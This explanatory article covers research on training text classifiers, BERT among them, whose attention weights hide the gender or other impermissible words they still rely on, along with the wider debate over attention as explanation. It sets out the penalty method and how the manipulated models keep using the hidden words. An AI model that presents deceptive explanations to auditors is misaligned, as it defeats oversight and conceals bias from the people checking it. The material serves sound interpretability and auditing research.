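# "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations": training models whose attention hides the words they use

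## Attention weights as explanations, and the tests on finished models

A language model can give almost no attention to chosen words, such as "she" or "Mr.", and still base its predictions on them. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained such models by adding a penalty for attention to the chosen words. On most tasks, the models were about as accurate as those trained without the penalty.

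Attention is a component of neural networks that process text. Researchers introduced it in 2014 for machine translation, where it matched the words of a translation with the words of the original, and it soon spread to most kinds of language model. For each text, it computes numbers called attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a sum that the model then uses. These weights can be shown as coloured shading over the text, and many researchers came to read the shading as an explanation of the model's prediction, with darker words mattering more. By 2019, researchers were openly disputing this interpretation.

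### From scores to a prediction

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. Before applying attention, most models pass these vectors through an encoder, which often mixes some information from other tokens into each token's representation.

Call the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The model first computes a score for each token, for instance by multiplying its representation with a vector $q$ that it learned in training, so that $s_i = q^\top h_i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

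$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, if three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then multiplies each representation by its weight and adds up the results to get $c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$. A final layer computes a probability for each label, such as "surgeon" or "physician", from $c$.

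People read the weights as importance because a token with a weight of zero adds nothing to $c$, and $c$ is the final layer's only input. But if the encoder has already copied information about "she" into the representation of the next word, the weight on "she" no longer measures how much the prediction depends on "she".

Pruthi and colleagues used three text classifiers that differ in how much the tokens mix before attention. The simplest applies attention directly to word embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for each word of its vocabulary. It has no encoder, so the tokens do not mix before attention. The second model puts a BiLSTM between the embeddings and attention. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A bidirectional one does this from both ends, so the representation at each position contains some information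 about the words before and after it.

The third classifier is BERT, a much larger model of a type called a transformer. The version they used has 12 layers, in which tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. BERT places a special classification token (CLS) at the start of every text, and the classifier makes its prediction from that token's final representation. Someone who wants to know which words drove the prediction would therefore look at the weights that CLS gives to the other tokens, either averaged over the heads or head by head.

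### Why anyone relied on the weights

An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model's prediction depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a biography "surgeon" and the shading falls on "orthopaedic" and "trauma". That explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relied on "Mr." In an audit, where someone other than the model's maker examines it, a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none because it can mislead the auditor.

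One area where the difference mattered in practice was gender bias in hiring software. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. One classifier was a recurrent network with attention, and they wrote that its "attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive". Their example was a biography of Bill Gates in which "software" and "architect" had very large weights and the network predicted "software engineer".

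De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies and used attention to find which remaining words stood in for gender. A second network, trained to predict gender from the cleaned texts, gave the most total attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". For every occupation, the occupation classifier gave "women" larger weights when trained without the explicit gender words than with them. They took this shift as a sign that the classifier was using proxies for gender. They made the same comparison for "she".

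They based their case for bias on more than attention weights. They also swapped the gender words in the test biographies, which changed 4.6% of the attention network's predictions, and measured how much more often each classifier recognised men than women in the same job. They used the attention weights to support a narrower claim about which words the network used. But an auditor who checked only the attention weights would clear any biased model that happened to have low weights on gender words.

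### Changing the weights of a trained model

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both conditions on trained models for classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

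For the first condition, they used two measures of importance, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input at a given word. Leave-one-out is cruder and measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they have no relation and −1 when one reverses the other. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on the IMDb film reviews, between 0.07 and 0.21 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, and −0.02 on one of the question-answering tasks. It was below 0.5 on every dataset. The correlations between attention and leave-one-out were similar, ranging from −0.01 to 0.47.

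Attention weights correlated more strongly with the gradient when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that handles each token separately. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, and on IMDb they rose to about 0.67. A good part of the mismatch therefore comes from the BiLSTM mixing tokens before attention, as one would expect from how the weights enter the sum.

For the second condition they first shuffled the weights of each text at random, 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. Often it was tiny, even where one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review the original weights picked out the word "waste"; shuffling them moved the output by a median of 0.006. They then searched deliberately for weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the prediction nearly unchanged. To measure the change in prediction they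 used the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |\hat y_{1k} - \hat y_{2k}|$$

They allowed the prediction to change by up to 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. Within that limit they maximised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new weights, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69. For many texts the search came close to the maximum. In the review with "waste", for example, weight could move to the word "was" while the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Discharge summaries of diabetic patients were an exception. Moving weight off a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words indicated the diagnosis.

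Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that the model's attention component might hardly ever compute the weights they found. Their critics later focused on the second point.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the importance of the representations that reach the attention component. They did not test the encoder. Their main models were hierarchical, applying attention to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences of a document. In a finished model, they set the largest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer.

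The decision stayed the same in 90.9% of cases on Yahoo Answers questions, 89.8% on Amazon reviews, 89.6% on Yelp reviews and 85.6% on IMDb reviews. Serrano and Smith found this startling, since the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. Redundancy must explain some of it, since a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. The weights still carried some information. In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in only 1.3% to 2.7%.

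Another test removed items one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision flipped. If attention ranked importance well, this should take few removals. In ten of the 16 models that had an encoder, a ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than the ranking by attention for more than half of the test documents. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the pattern in Jain and Wallace's correlations. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, not a fail-safe one. That seems a fair summary of both sets of experiments, and it is much milder than the title "Attention is not Explanation".

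### Is disagreement evidence?

A low correlation between attention and another method for scoring the importance of words shows little if such methods also disagree with one another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attention and five newer scoring methods with one another. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, hardly any two methods agreed. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same underlying quantity, had an average τ of only 0.04 on short film-review sentences.

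Kendall's τ may also be too strict, because it compares the order of all the tokens in a text. In one example from Neely and colleagues, almost every method marked the word "technically" as important and the shaded texts looked similar, but the average correlation was only 0.01. They also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking for a method to recover.

This undoes much of Jain and Wallace's result for transformers and for tasks that compare two texts, but much less of it for a BiLSTM on film reviews. On IMDb, Neely and colleagues found that the five methods correlated with each other at 0.56 to 0.94, while attention correlated with them at only 0.20 to 0.25. Some of the agreement among the five is built in, since two pairs of methods compute their scores in much the same way. LIME works differently from the other four, since it fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around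 one text. It still correlated with them at 0.56 to 0.65, so attention was a real outlier in this setting.

### Weights that no model produced

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiment with swapped weights. The first of their two objections was that no model had produced the swapped weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand. Nobody would have received those weights as an explanation.

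Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number between negative and positive, so many different weightings will produce the same number. Those alternatives do not make the model's own weighting false or meaningless, particularly if the goal is a plausible account. They did grant that very different weights with the same prediction are a real problem for someone who wants a faithful account.

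Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions with uniform weights, the same for every token, and compared F1 scores (F1 combines the share of correct alarms with the share of cases found; 1 is perfect). Learned attention scored 0.964 on the AG News articles and uniform attention 0.960. On the newsgroup posts, the scores were 0.942 and 0.934. If a model does as well without learned weights, changing those weights will have little effect, so results on such datasets cannot settle the dispute. The gap was larger on the diabetes task, 0.775 against 0.706, and Wiegreffe and Pinter kept that task along with anemia, IMDb and SST, the Stanford collection of sentences from film reviews.

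To meet their own first objection, they trained an adversary: a complete model that has to make the same predictions as an ordinary base model while its attention weights move as far as possible from the base model's. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \mu \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary, $b$ for the base model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) grows as the two sets of weights drift apart. The coefficient $\mu$ sets how much the drift counts. Because one set of parameters must now serve all texts, the adversary has far less freedom than a separate search for each text. It succeeded all the same, if less dramatically. On IMDb one adversary scored an F1 of 0.906, level with the base model's 0.902, at an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405.

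Were the adversary's weights as good an account of the text as the original ones? Wiegreffe and Pinter devised a diagnostic for this. They took a simple model that looks at each token in isolation and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere, in training and in testing. Weights that sit on informative words should help such a model, and weights that sit on uninformative words should hurt it. The F1 scores were:

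| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with the ones it learned for itself on all four datasets. This is the best evidence in the exchange that normal training puts weight on words that matter. The adversary's weights did badly except on Anemia, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the dataset's many positive cases, each marked by a few telling words, and to the adversary having moved less far from the base model there than on the other tasks.

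They concluded that an adversary cannot easily fake what attention learns, but the same results might worry an auditor. With the setting of $\mu$ used in the diagnostic, the IMDb adversary still had an F1 of 0.905, and its divergence from the base model was 0.615, not far below the maximum. It was a complete and accurate model, yet its own weights, computed in the normal way, were poor guides to the informative words. The objection to Jain and Wallace's hand-inserted weights therefore does not apply to it. The diagnostic exposes the problem, but a person who sees only the shaded text does not have that test available.

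This adversary's training pushes its weights away from another model's in whatever direction is easiest, without trying to hide particular words. The human readers whom Pruthi and colleagues later recruited did not find its highlighted words convincing. A company with a biased hiring model would want low weights on the gender words, sensible-looking weights on all the others, and predictions that still use gender. Can someone train a model whose weights mislead in that way?

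## The training experiment: less attention, nearly the same accuracy

Pruthi and colleagues first listed the impermissible tokens, the words that the model should learn to attend to less, such as "he", "she", "Mr." and "Ms." They penalised the model for attending to these words, but not for using them. The rest of the training objective rewards correct predictions as usual, so training still favours a model that uses the words if they help with the task.

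### The penalty

A classifier learns by minimising a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct labels. Pruthi's team minimised a sum instead:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of attention weights for one text. The mask $m$ is a list of the same length, with a 1 for each impermissible token and a 0 for every other token. The product $\alpha^\top m$ is the total weight on the impermissible tokens, and $1 - \alpha^\top m$ is the weight on all the others. The attention mass is the average of $\alpha^\top m$ over the test texts, in percent. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes attention to impermissible tokens. The experiment used values of 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 1.

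In one of the paper's original models, gender words received 51.4% of the attention. For a text with that share and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $-\log(1 - 0.514) \approx 0.72$. This is about the same as the loss of a classifier that gives each of two labels a probability of one half, which is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the share falls to 1.3%, the penalty falls to 0.013. With $\lambda = 0.1$, both penalties are a tenth as large.

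The derivative of $\mathcal{R}$ with respect to the score of an impermissible token $i$ is $\lambda\alpha_i$, so training lowers the scores of the most heavily weighted impermissible tokens fastest and slows once their weights are small. The penalty depends only on the total weight on impermissible tokens, so it does not push weight off an informative word like "orthopaedic".

By contrast, the KL term that Wiegreffe and Pinter used for their adversary takes weight off "orthopaedic" as readily as off "Mr." Inventing a base model with all its attention on the impermissible tokens would not turn that term into the new penalty, because the KL divergence divides by the base model's weights, which would be zero for every other word.

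For BERT, the penalty also needs a rule for combining the attention heads. With $H$ for the set of heads and $\alpha_h$ for the weights in head $h$, Pruthi and colleagues used two versions:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\log(1 - \alpha_h^\top m), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{max}} = -\lambda \min_{h \in H}\log(1 - \alpha_h^\top m)$$

The minimum in the second formula picks out the head with the most weight on impermissible tokens, because the logarithm is lowest there. Suppose one head of 12 gives these tokens 90% of its attention and the other 11 give them none. The average across heads is then 7.5%. At $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.19 in the mean version and 2.3 in the maximum version. The maximum version was designed for the case where an auditor checks the heads one by one.

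### Tasks that need the impermissible tokens

The experiment is informative only if the impermissible tokens matter for the task, so Pruthi and colleagues chose or built four binary classification tasks to meet this condition.

The occupation task uses only the surgeons and other physicians from the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. The two groups' biographies use similar words, and more than 80% of the surgeons are men. In the original task, which had 28 occupations, deleting the gender words left accuracy roughly unchanged. To make these words more useful for classification, Pruthi's team kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga's test data; at that starting share, the cut would leave fewer than two women per 100 surgeons. "Ms." is therefore strong evidence that the person is not a surgeon.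 Gender words, the impermissible tokens here, make up 6.5% of the text.

The gender identification task is easy by design, because a model can get every case right by using the pronouns. The team labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns, and threw out any with no gendered pronouns or with both kinds.

The sentiment task pairs each sentence from a set of film reviews (SST) with the opening sentence of a random Wikipedia page, which is usually a neutral statement of fact. All the review words are impermissible, and they make up about 45.5% of the text. A model that really ignored them could only guess whether the review was positive.

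The last dataset consists of recommendation letters for graduate school, and the task is to predict whether the applicant got in. The letter writers also gave each student a rank and a percentile score, which appear at the end of the text. Only the rank and score are impermissible, and they make up 1.6% of the tokens.

Pruthi and colleagues used accuracy to test whether a manipulated model still uses the impermissible tokens, since the reliability of attention weights is the point in dispute. They trained each type of model on texts with the impermissible tokens deleted or replaced by neutral words, and measured its accuracy. If a manipulated model scores higher than this baseline, the extra accuracy must come from the impermissible tokens, however little attention they get.

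De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict gender with 68.2% accuracy even from biographies without the gender words, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not undermine the inference, because the comparison model can also use the remaining hints of gender and still scores lower. But the comparison measures reliance on the listed words only, and a model's reliance on gender as a whole may be greater.

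### Results on occupation and gender

The table gives test accuracy, with the attention mass in parentheses. The BERT rows are for the maximum version of the penalty and give the attention mass of whichever head has the most.

| Task and model | Trained without the tokens | Original model | Manipulated model (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, embedding | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
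| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (99.7%) | 97.4% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender, embedding | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.000001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (99.7%) | 99.8% (under 0.0001%) |

On gender identification, it is hard to dispute that the manipulated BiLSTM still uses the pronouns. It gives them almost no attention and classifies every example correctly, but the same architecture reaches only 63.3% accuracy without them.

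The evidence is weaker for the occupation task. The gender words raise the embedding model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. That is still about 125 of the 5,037 biographies in the test set, more than chance would plausibly produce, and it removes about 40% of the errors the model would otherwise make. But the model classifies the great majority of biographies correctly without the gender words, and an auditor cannot tell from accuracy alone which individual predictions depended on gender.

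Even without manipulation, averaging over BERT's heads can hide how much attention a single head gives to gender words. In the original occupation model, the average was 13.9%, but the highest for any head was 99.7%. The mean version of the penalty worked as well as the maximum version, with an accuracy of 97.2% and less than 0.001% of attention on gender words.

Pruthi and colleagues selected their models in a way that helps accuracy a little. They evaluated each model on a separate development set after every pass through the training data. Among the versions whose accuracy was within 2% of the original model's, they kept the one with the lowest attention mass. The reported accuracies come from test data that played no part in this selection, and a company with something to hide could choose its model the same way.

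A group at the University of Amsterdam later checked the results. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, ran each experiment with five random seeds, which set the random starting point of training. They used the original code and also wrote their own version of the BERT classifier. They could not rerun the recommendation-letter experiment because the original team kept the letters private, and they chose not to repeat the study of human readers.

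The occupation results barely changed. The manipulated embedding model reached 96.1% accuracy with an attention mass of 1.5%, compared with 93.4% accuracy for the model without gender words. On gender identification, the models without pronouns did better than before: 71.0% for the embedding model, 71.1% for the BiLSTM and 82.3% for BERT. This narrows the gap for BERT to less than 18 points, which is still far too large to dismiss. Attention in the ordinary, unmanipulated models changed more. On occupation, BERT's highest head had an attention mass of 65.5%, down from 99.7% originally.

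The original team also told Habacker and colleagues that it had not tuned any training settings. Hiding the words a model uses evidently doesn't require careful engineering, at least on these two tasks.

### Where accuracy fell

On the sentiment task, the two smaller models could not combine low attention on the review with high accuracy. The original embedding model was 70.7% accurate and put just under half its attention on the review. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it was 67.9% accurate but still put 36.4% of its attention there. At $\lambda = 1$ its attention on the review dropped to 8.7%, and its accuracy fell to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% as its attention on the review fell from 77.7% to 0.07%. It must still have used the reviews to some extent, since it scored 49.1% without them. BERT's accuracy barely changed, falling from 90.8% to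 90.2%.

Pruthi and colleagues guessed that the smaller models had too few parameters to satisfy both demands. Habacker and colleagues tested this by enlarging the word embeddings from 128 numbers per word to 256 and then 512. Larger embeddings did not raise the scores at $\lambda = 1$. The embedding model scored 51.8%, 51.0% and 51.8% at the three sizes, and the BiLSTM scored 64.9%, 62.1% and 57.3%.

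"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" suggests that the smaller models lost accuracy on the sentiment task because of the task itself. In a biography, only a few words are impermissible and many others help to predict the occupation, but in the sentiment task every useful word is impermissible. This probably explains why the sentiment task is harder, but it can't be the full explanation, because BERT had the same impermissible words and kept its accuracy. Testing the smaller models with wider embeddings doesn't settle whether size explains the difference. BERT has 109 million parameters, compared with fewer than 7 million in the smaller models at their original size, and it was already trained on other text.

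BERT's ability to keep nearly all of its accuracy on this task also seems to depend on details of the training, so it is less certain than the original results suggest. When Habacker and colleagues used their own version of the classifier, accuracy at $\lambda = 1$ fell from 91.2% to 85.4% with the mean penalty and from 91.1% to 86.0% with the maximum penalty. With the original code, it stayed near 92%. They suspect that small differences in training settings caused the gap, but did not confirm this. The manipulated models were still using the reviews, since their version of the classifier scored 52.8% without them.

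On the reference letters, the penalty may have stopped the model from relying on ranks and percentiles, in which case the low attention weights correctly reflected how little it used them. The original BiLSTM scored 77.5%, and the one trained without ranks and percentiles scored 74.7%. At $\lambda = 1$ the manipulated BiLSTM scored 74.2%, so there is no sign that it used them at all. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the model kept an accuracy of 76.9%, but its attention mass on them fell only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

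The other two architectures did combine low attention with the higher accuracy. The embedding model scored 76.9% at an attention mass of 0.1%, compared with 74.2% without the ranks, and BERT with the maximum penalty scored 75.9%, compared with 68.2%. But the original embedding model already gave the ranks and percentiles only 2.3% of its attention, not much more than their share of the text, so an auditor reading those weights would probably have overlooked them too.

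A penalty on attention can therefore remove a model's reliance on part of its input or merely hide it, and the attention weights look the same either way. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports both outcomes in models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. To make the instruction govern the robot's actions, one method penalized attention to the images. This raised language's share of attention above 90% in every model. The penalty worked in the SmolVLA models, although another method gave higher success rates. It failed in π0 and π0.5, and the paper calls attention amounts "an incomplete measure of information flow".

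### Copying, reversing and translating

Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated models that generate a sequence of tokens. For each token, such a model computes new attention weights over the input, and people usually read these weights as an alignment that shows which input word the output word comes from. They applied the penalty to attention on that input word, so the impermissible token changed at every step.

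Three of the tasks were artificial: copying a sequence of up to 32 random tokens, reversing it, and swapping the tokens in each pair. Because the tokens are random, the model can't infer the one it needs from the rest of the input. If it reliably writes the correct token, it must have used the impermissible one, and showing this requires no comparison model. At $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on reversing and swapping was 99.8%, while the attention mass on impermissible tokens fell from about 94% to 0.03% or less.

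Copying looked like an exception because unstable training lowered its average accuracy to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.8% of a model with uniform attention. Habacker and colleagues got 99.9% in their rerun, and when they obtained the results of the original five runs, the standard deviation was 10.5 points. These tasks also need attention less than one might expect. Models with no attention got between 84.1% and 96.4% of the tokens right using only the encoder's summary of the input.

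Translation is a more realistic test. The models translated short image descriptions from English to German, and a program called Fast Align estimated which English word each German word came from. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attention in the translation model | BLEU | Attention mass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 20.6% |
| Manipulated, λ = 0.1 | 23.7 | 7.0% |
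| Manipulated, λ = 1 | 20.6 | 1.1% |
| Uniform | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| None | 14.9 | – |

The weaker penalty lowered the score by 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between runs. The stronger one lowered it by 3.8 points, about 40% of the drop for a model with no attention, which is too much to call "nearly the same accuracy". Even so, the manipulated models scored higher than models with uniform attention or none. Pruthi and colleagues infer that attention helps these models learn in some way that doesn't depend on matching words with their translations.

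In the rerun, Habacker and colleagues found similar BLEU scores: 24.9 without a penalty, 24.3 with the weaker penalty and 21.1 with the stronger one. The weaker penalty, however, only reduced the attention mass from 24.5% to 16.8%, much less than in the original experiment. The stronger penalty removed nearly all of the attention mass, but BLEU again fell by almost four points.

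## How the manipulated models kept using the words

A manipulated model that classifies biographies by their pronouns must get information from the pronouns to its final layer, even with almost no attention on them. Pruthi and colleagues found evidence of two ways that "she" can affect the weighted sum $c$ when its weight is close to zero. Other tokens' representations can contain the information, or the representation of "she" can be so large that a tiny weight is enough.

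### Information that moves before attention

To separate the two routes, they set the attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero in the manipulated gender identification models after training, so that the pronouns' own representations add nothing to $c$. The University of Amsterdam group's released code for this task lists seven pronouns: he, she, her, his, him, himself and herself.

The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, far more than the 63.3% it reached when trained without pronouns. Its recurrent connections must have carried information from the pronouns to other positions before attention. The embedding model, which has no connections between tokens before attention, fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, since half the biographies are of women.

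The BiLSTM's result was almost certain in advance. The pronouns already had less than 0.000001% of its attention, and every number in an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, so their own vectors could hardly have contributed anything. The embedding model's result is more informative, because removing the 0.8% of its attention that was on pronouns reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to no better than chance. It had not learned to use the other hints of gender, which give a model trained without pronouns an accuracy of 66.8%.

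### Larger vectors behind small weights

Pruthi and colleagues also tracked the length of the pronouns' embedding vectors during training. The vectors grew considerably in the manipulated embedding model but not in the BiLSTM. The growth alone is only suggestive, but together with the zeroing test it makes a good case that long vectors made up for the small attention weights.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take a text of ten tokens in which nine have a score of 0 and the gender word has a score of 2.2. Softmax gives the gender word a weight of

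$$\frac{e^{2.2}}{e^{2.2} + 9} \approx 0.50$$

If training lowers the word's score to −2.2, its weight falls to about 0.012. To add as much to the sum as before, the word's vector must be about 41 times as long in the direction the final layer uses.

Training can lower a word's weight and keep its contribution only because the score and the contribution depend on different directions of the word's vector. Making the whole vector 41 times longer would not work, because the score, $q^\top h$, would grow by the same factor, from −2.2 to about −90, and the weight would nearly vanish. Suppose that each vector in the invented example has just two numbers, that the first is the score, and that the final layer uses only the second. Training could then change the gender word's vector from $(2.2,\ 1)$ to $(-2.2,\ 41)$, which drops its weight to 0.012 and keeps its contribution at 0.50. Real embeddings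 in this model have 128 numbers, which leaves plenty of room to lower the score and raise what the final layer uses.

### Different seeds, different routes

For the copying, reversing and swapping tasks, Pruthi and colleagues compared pairs of manipulated models that differed only in their random seed. The two models in a pair often stayed accurate in different ways. In some models, the attention went to a position one or two away from the correct input token, where the encoder had presumably left a copy of the information. In others, all the attention went to the encoder's first position. The weighted sum is then the same at every step, so the model has to keep track of which token to write next without it.

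These last models resemble a model without attention, yet they performed better than one. In preliminary experiments, a few of them did so even with attention switched off after training, which supports the idea that attention helps a model learn.

The amount of attention left on the correct token also varied between runs. Habacker and colleagues published the spread of the original five runs. On the swapping task at $\lambda = 0.1$, accuracy was practically identical in every run, at 99.9%, but the attention mass on the correct token averaged 24.4% with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. Because the routes differ from seed to seed, no single correction, such as shifting every weight by one position, would reveal which tokens each model actually depends on.

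### What the BERT experiment leaves open

BERT mixes tokens in each of its 12 layers, so Pruthi and colleagues tried to close the first route. In every layer, they multiplied the attention weights by a mask that let permissible and impermissible tokens draw only on tokens in their own group. The classification token, CLS, could draw on both groups, but no other token could draw on CLS, so it could not pass gender information to the permissible words.

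This still leaves CLS itself, which could attend to the gender words in all 12 layers. When Habacker and colleagues rebuilt the model, they first assumed that the penalty covered attention in every layer, but the original team told them that it covered only the last. CLS could therefore have picked up the gender word in, say, the fifth layer and carried the information forward in its own vector, while its weight on that word in the twelfth layer was close to zero.

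That is an inference from the two papers' descriptions of the model. Neither paper reports CLS's weights in the earlier layers, and recording them with the original code would show whether the inference is correct. But other explanations seem unlikely to account for most of the result. The manipulated BERT still identified gender almost perfectly, and longer vectors could hardly make up for such tiny weights in the last layer, because BERT rescales its vectors in every layer.

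The mask may also let through a little information about the gender words. Softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, including those that the mask then removes, so unless the code rescales the remaining weights, their size still depends on the gender words' scores. Either way, the experiment shows only that gender words can disappear from the last layer's weights, not from all of BERT's attention. Someone who looked at all 12 layers might have found them.

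### Models that nobody manipulated

Ordinary models can use words with low attention weights in the same two ways. Every BiLSTM and every transformer with more than one layer mixes information between tokens before its last use of attention, and the vectors in all of these models differ in length and direction. A low weight therefore never proves that a model did not use a word.

The penalty rewarded the manipulated models for keeping attention off the gender words. Ordinary training has no such reward, so these results don't show that ordinary attention weights are usually wrong. When trained without the penalty, the embedding model gave more than half of its attention to gender words in both biography tasks, and those words did matter there. Pruthi and colleagues write that any insight from attention "would rely on knowing the objective on which models were trained".

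This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who found learned attention hard to fake. They wanted a completely different set of attention weights, whereas Pruthi's team only wanted to remove attention from a few words. The two goals are nearly the same in the sentiment task, where every useful word was impermissible. There the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy, roughly as Wiegreffe and Pinter would have predicted.

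### Saliency instead of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued for measuring the effect of the input words directly, since attention weights come from one point in the computation and can miss a lot. They observed that researchers who study attention as explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model's developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods are designed to measure how much each input word mattered. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's embedding. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Occlusion works like leave-one-out but blanks out the word instead of deleting it.

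These methods typically trace the whole path from the input embeddings to the output, so they account for any information a BiLSTM has copied to neighbouring positions. They also take little compute, since most need no more than one forward and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

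"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" does not present saliency as conclusive. Blanking out a word creates a text unlike any in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. A separate score for each word also does not show how words act together. The paper accepts that attention may be a useful explanation for other users and purposes.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically what attention leaves out. They studied a transformer classifier with a single layer and derived exact formulas for its gradients. For the embedding model, which is simpler still, their result reduces to

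$$\nabla_{h_t} f = \alpha_t \left[\, w + \big(w^\top (h_t - c)\big)\, q \,\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $w$ contains the final layer's weights. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what token $t$ contributes at its present weight. The second is the effect of changing that weight. The factor $\alpha_t$ in front helps to explain why attention and gradients correlate in shallow models. Attention weights leave out everything in the brackets, including whether a word counts for or against the prediction. They also miss the opposite error, a word with a large weight whose vector the final layer ignores.

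In the invented example, let the other nine vectors be $(0,\ 0)$. After the manipulation, the gender word has the lowest attention weight, 0.012 against 0.11 for each of the others. But its gradient has a length of 0.49, only slightly below the earlier 0.56, compared with 0.12 for each of the others. The enlarged vector makes the bracket large, which offsets the small weight, so the word would still stand out by its gradient. Gradient × input also singles out the word, but its value changes from 1.05 to −0.59, which wrongly suggests that the word now counts against the output.

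Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the effects. For long texts, a word's LIME score is roughly 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution to the final layer's output and that of the placeholder that replaces it. The manipulation preserves the gender word's contribution, so LIME should give that word a similar score before and after. All of these formulas hold for one layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that they may not hold for deeper networks.

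### Removing input from large language models

Most of the original dispute was about encoder models that classify text, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. Recent studies have compared attention with the effects of removal in large language models, which have hundreds of attention heads.

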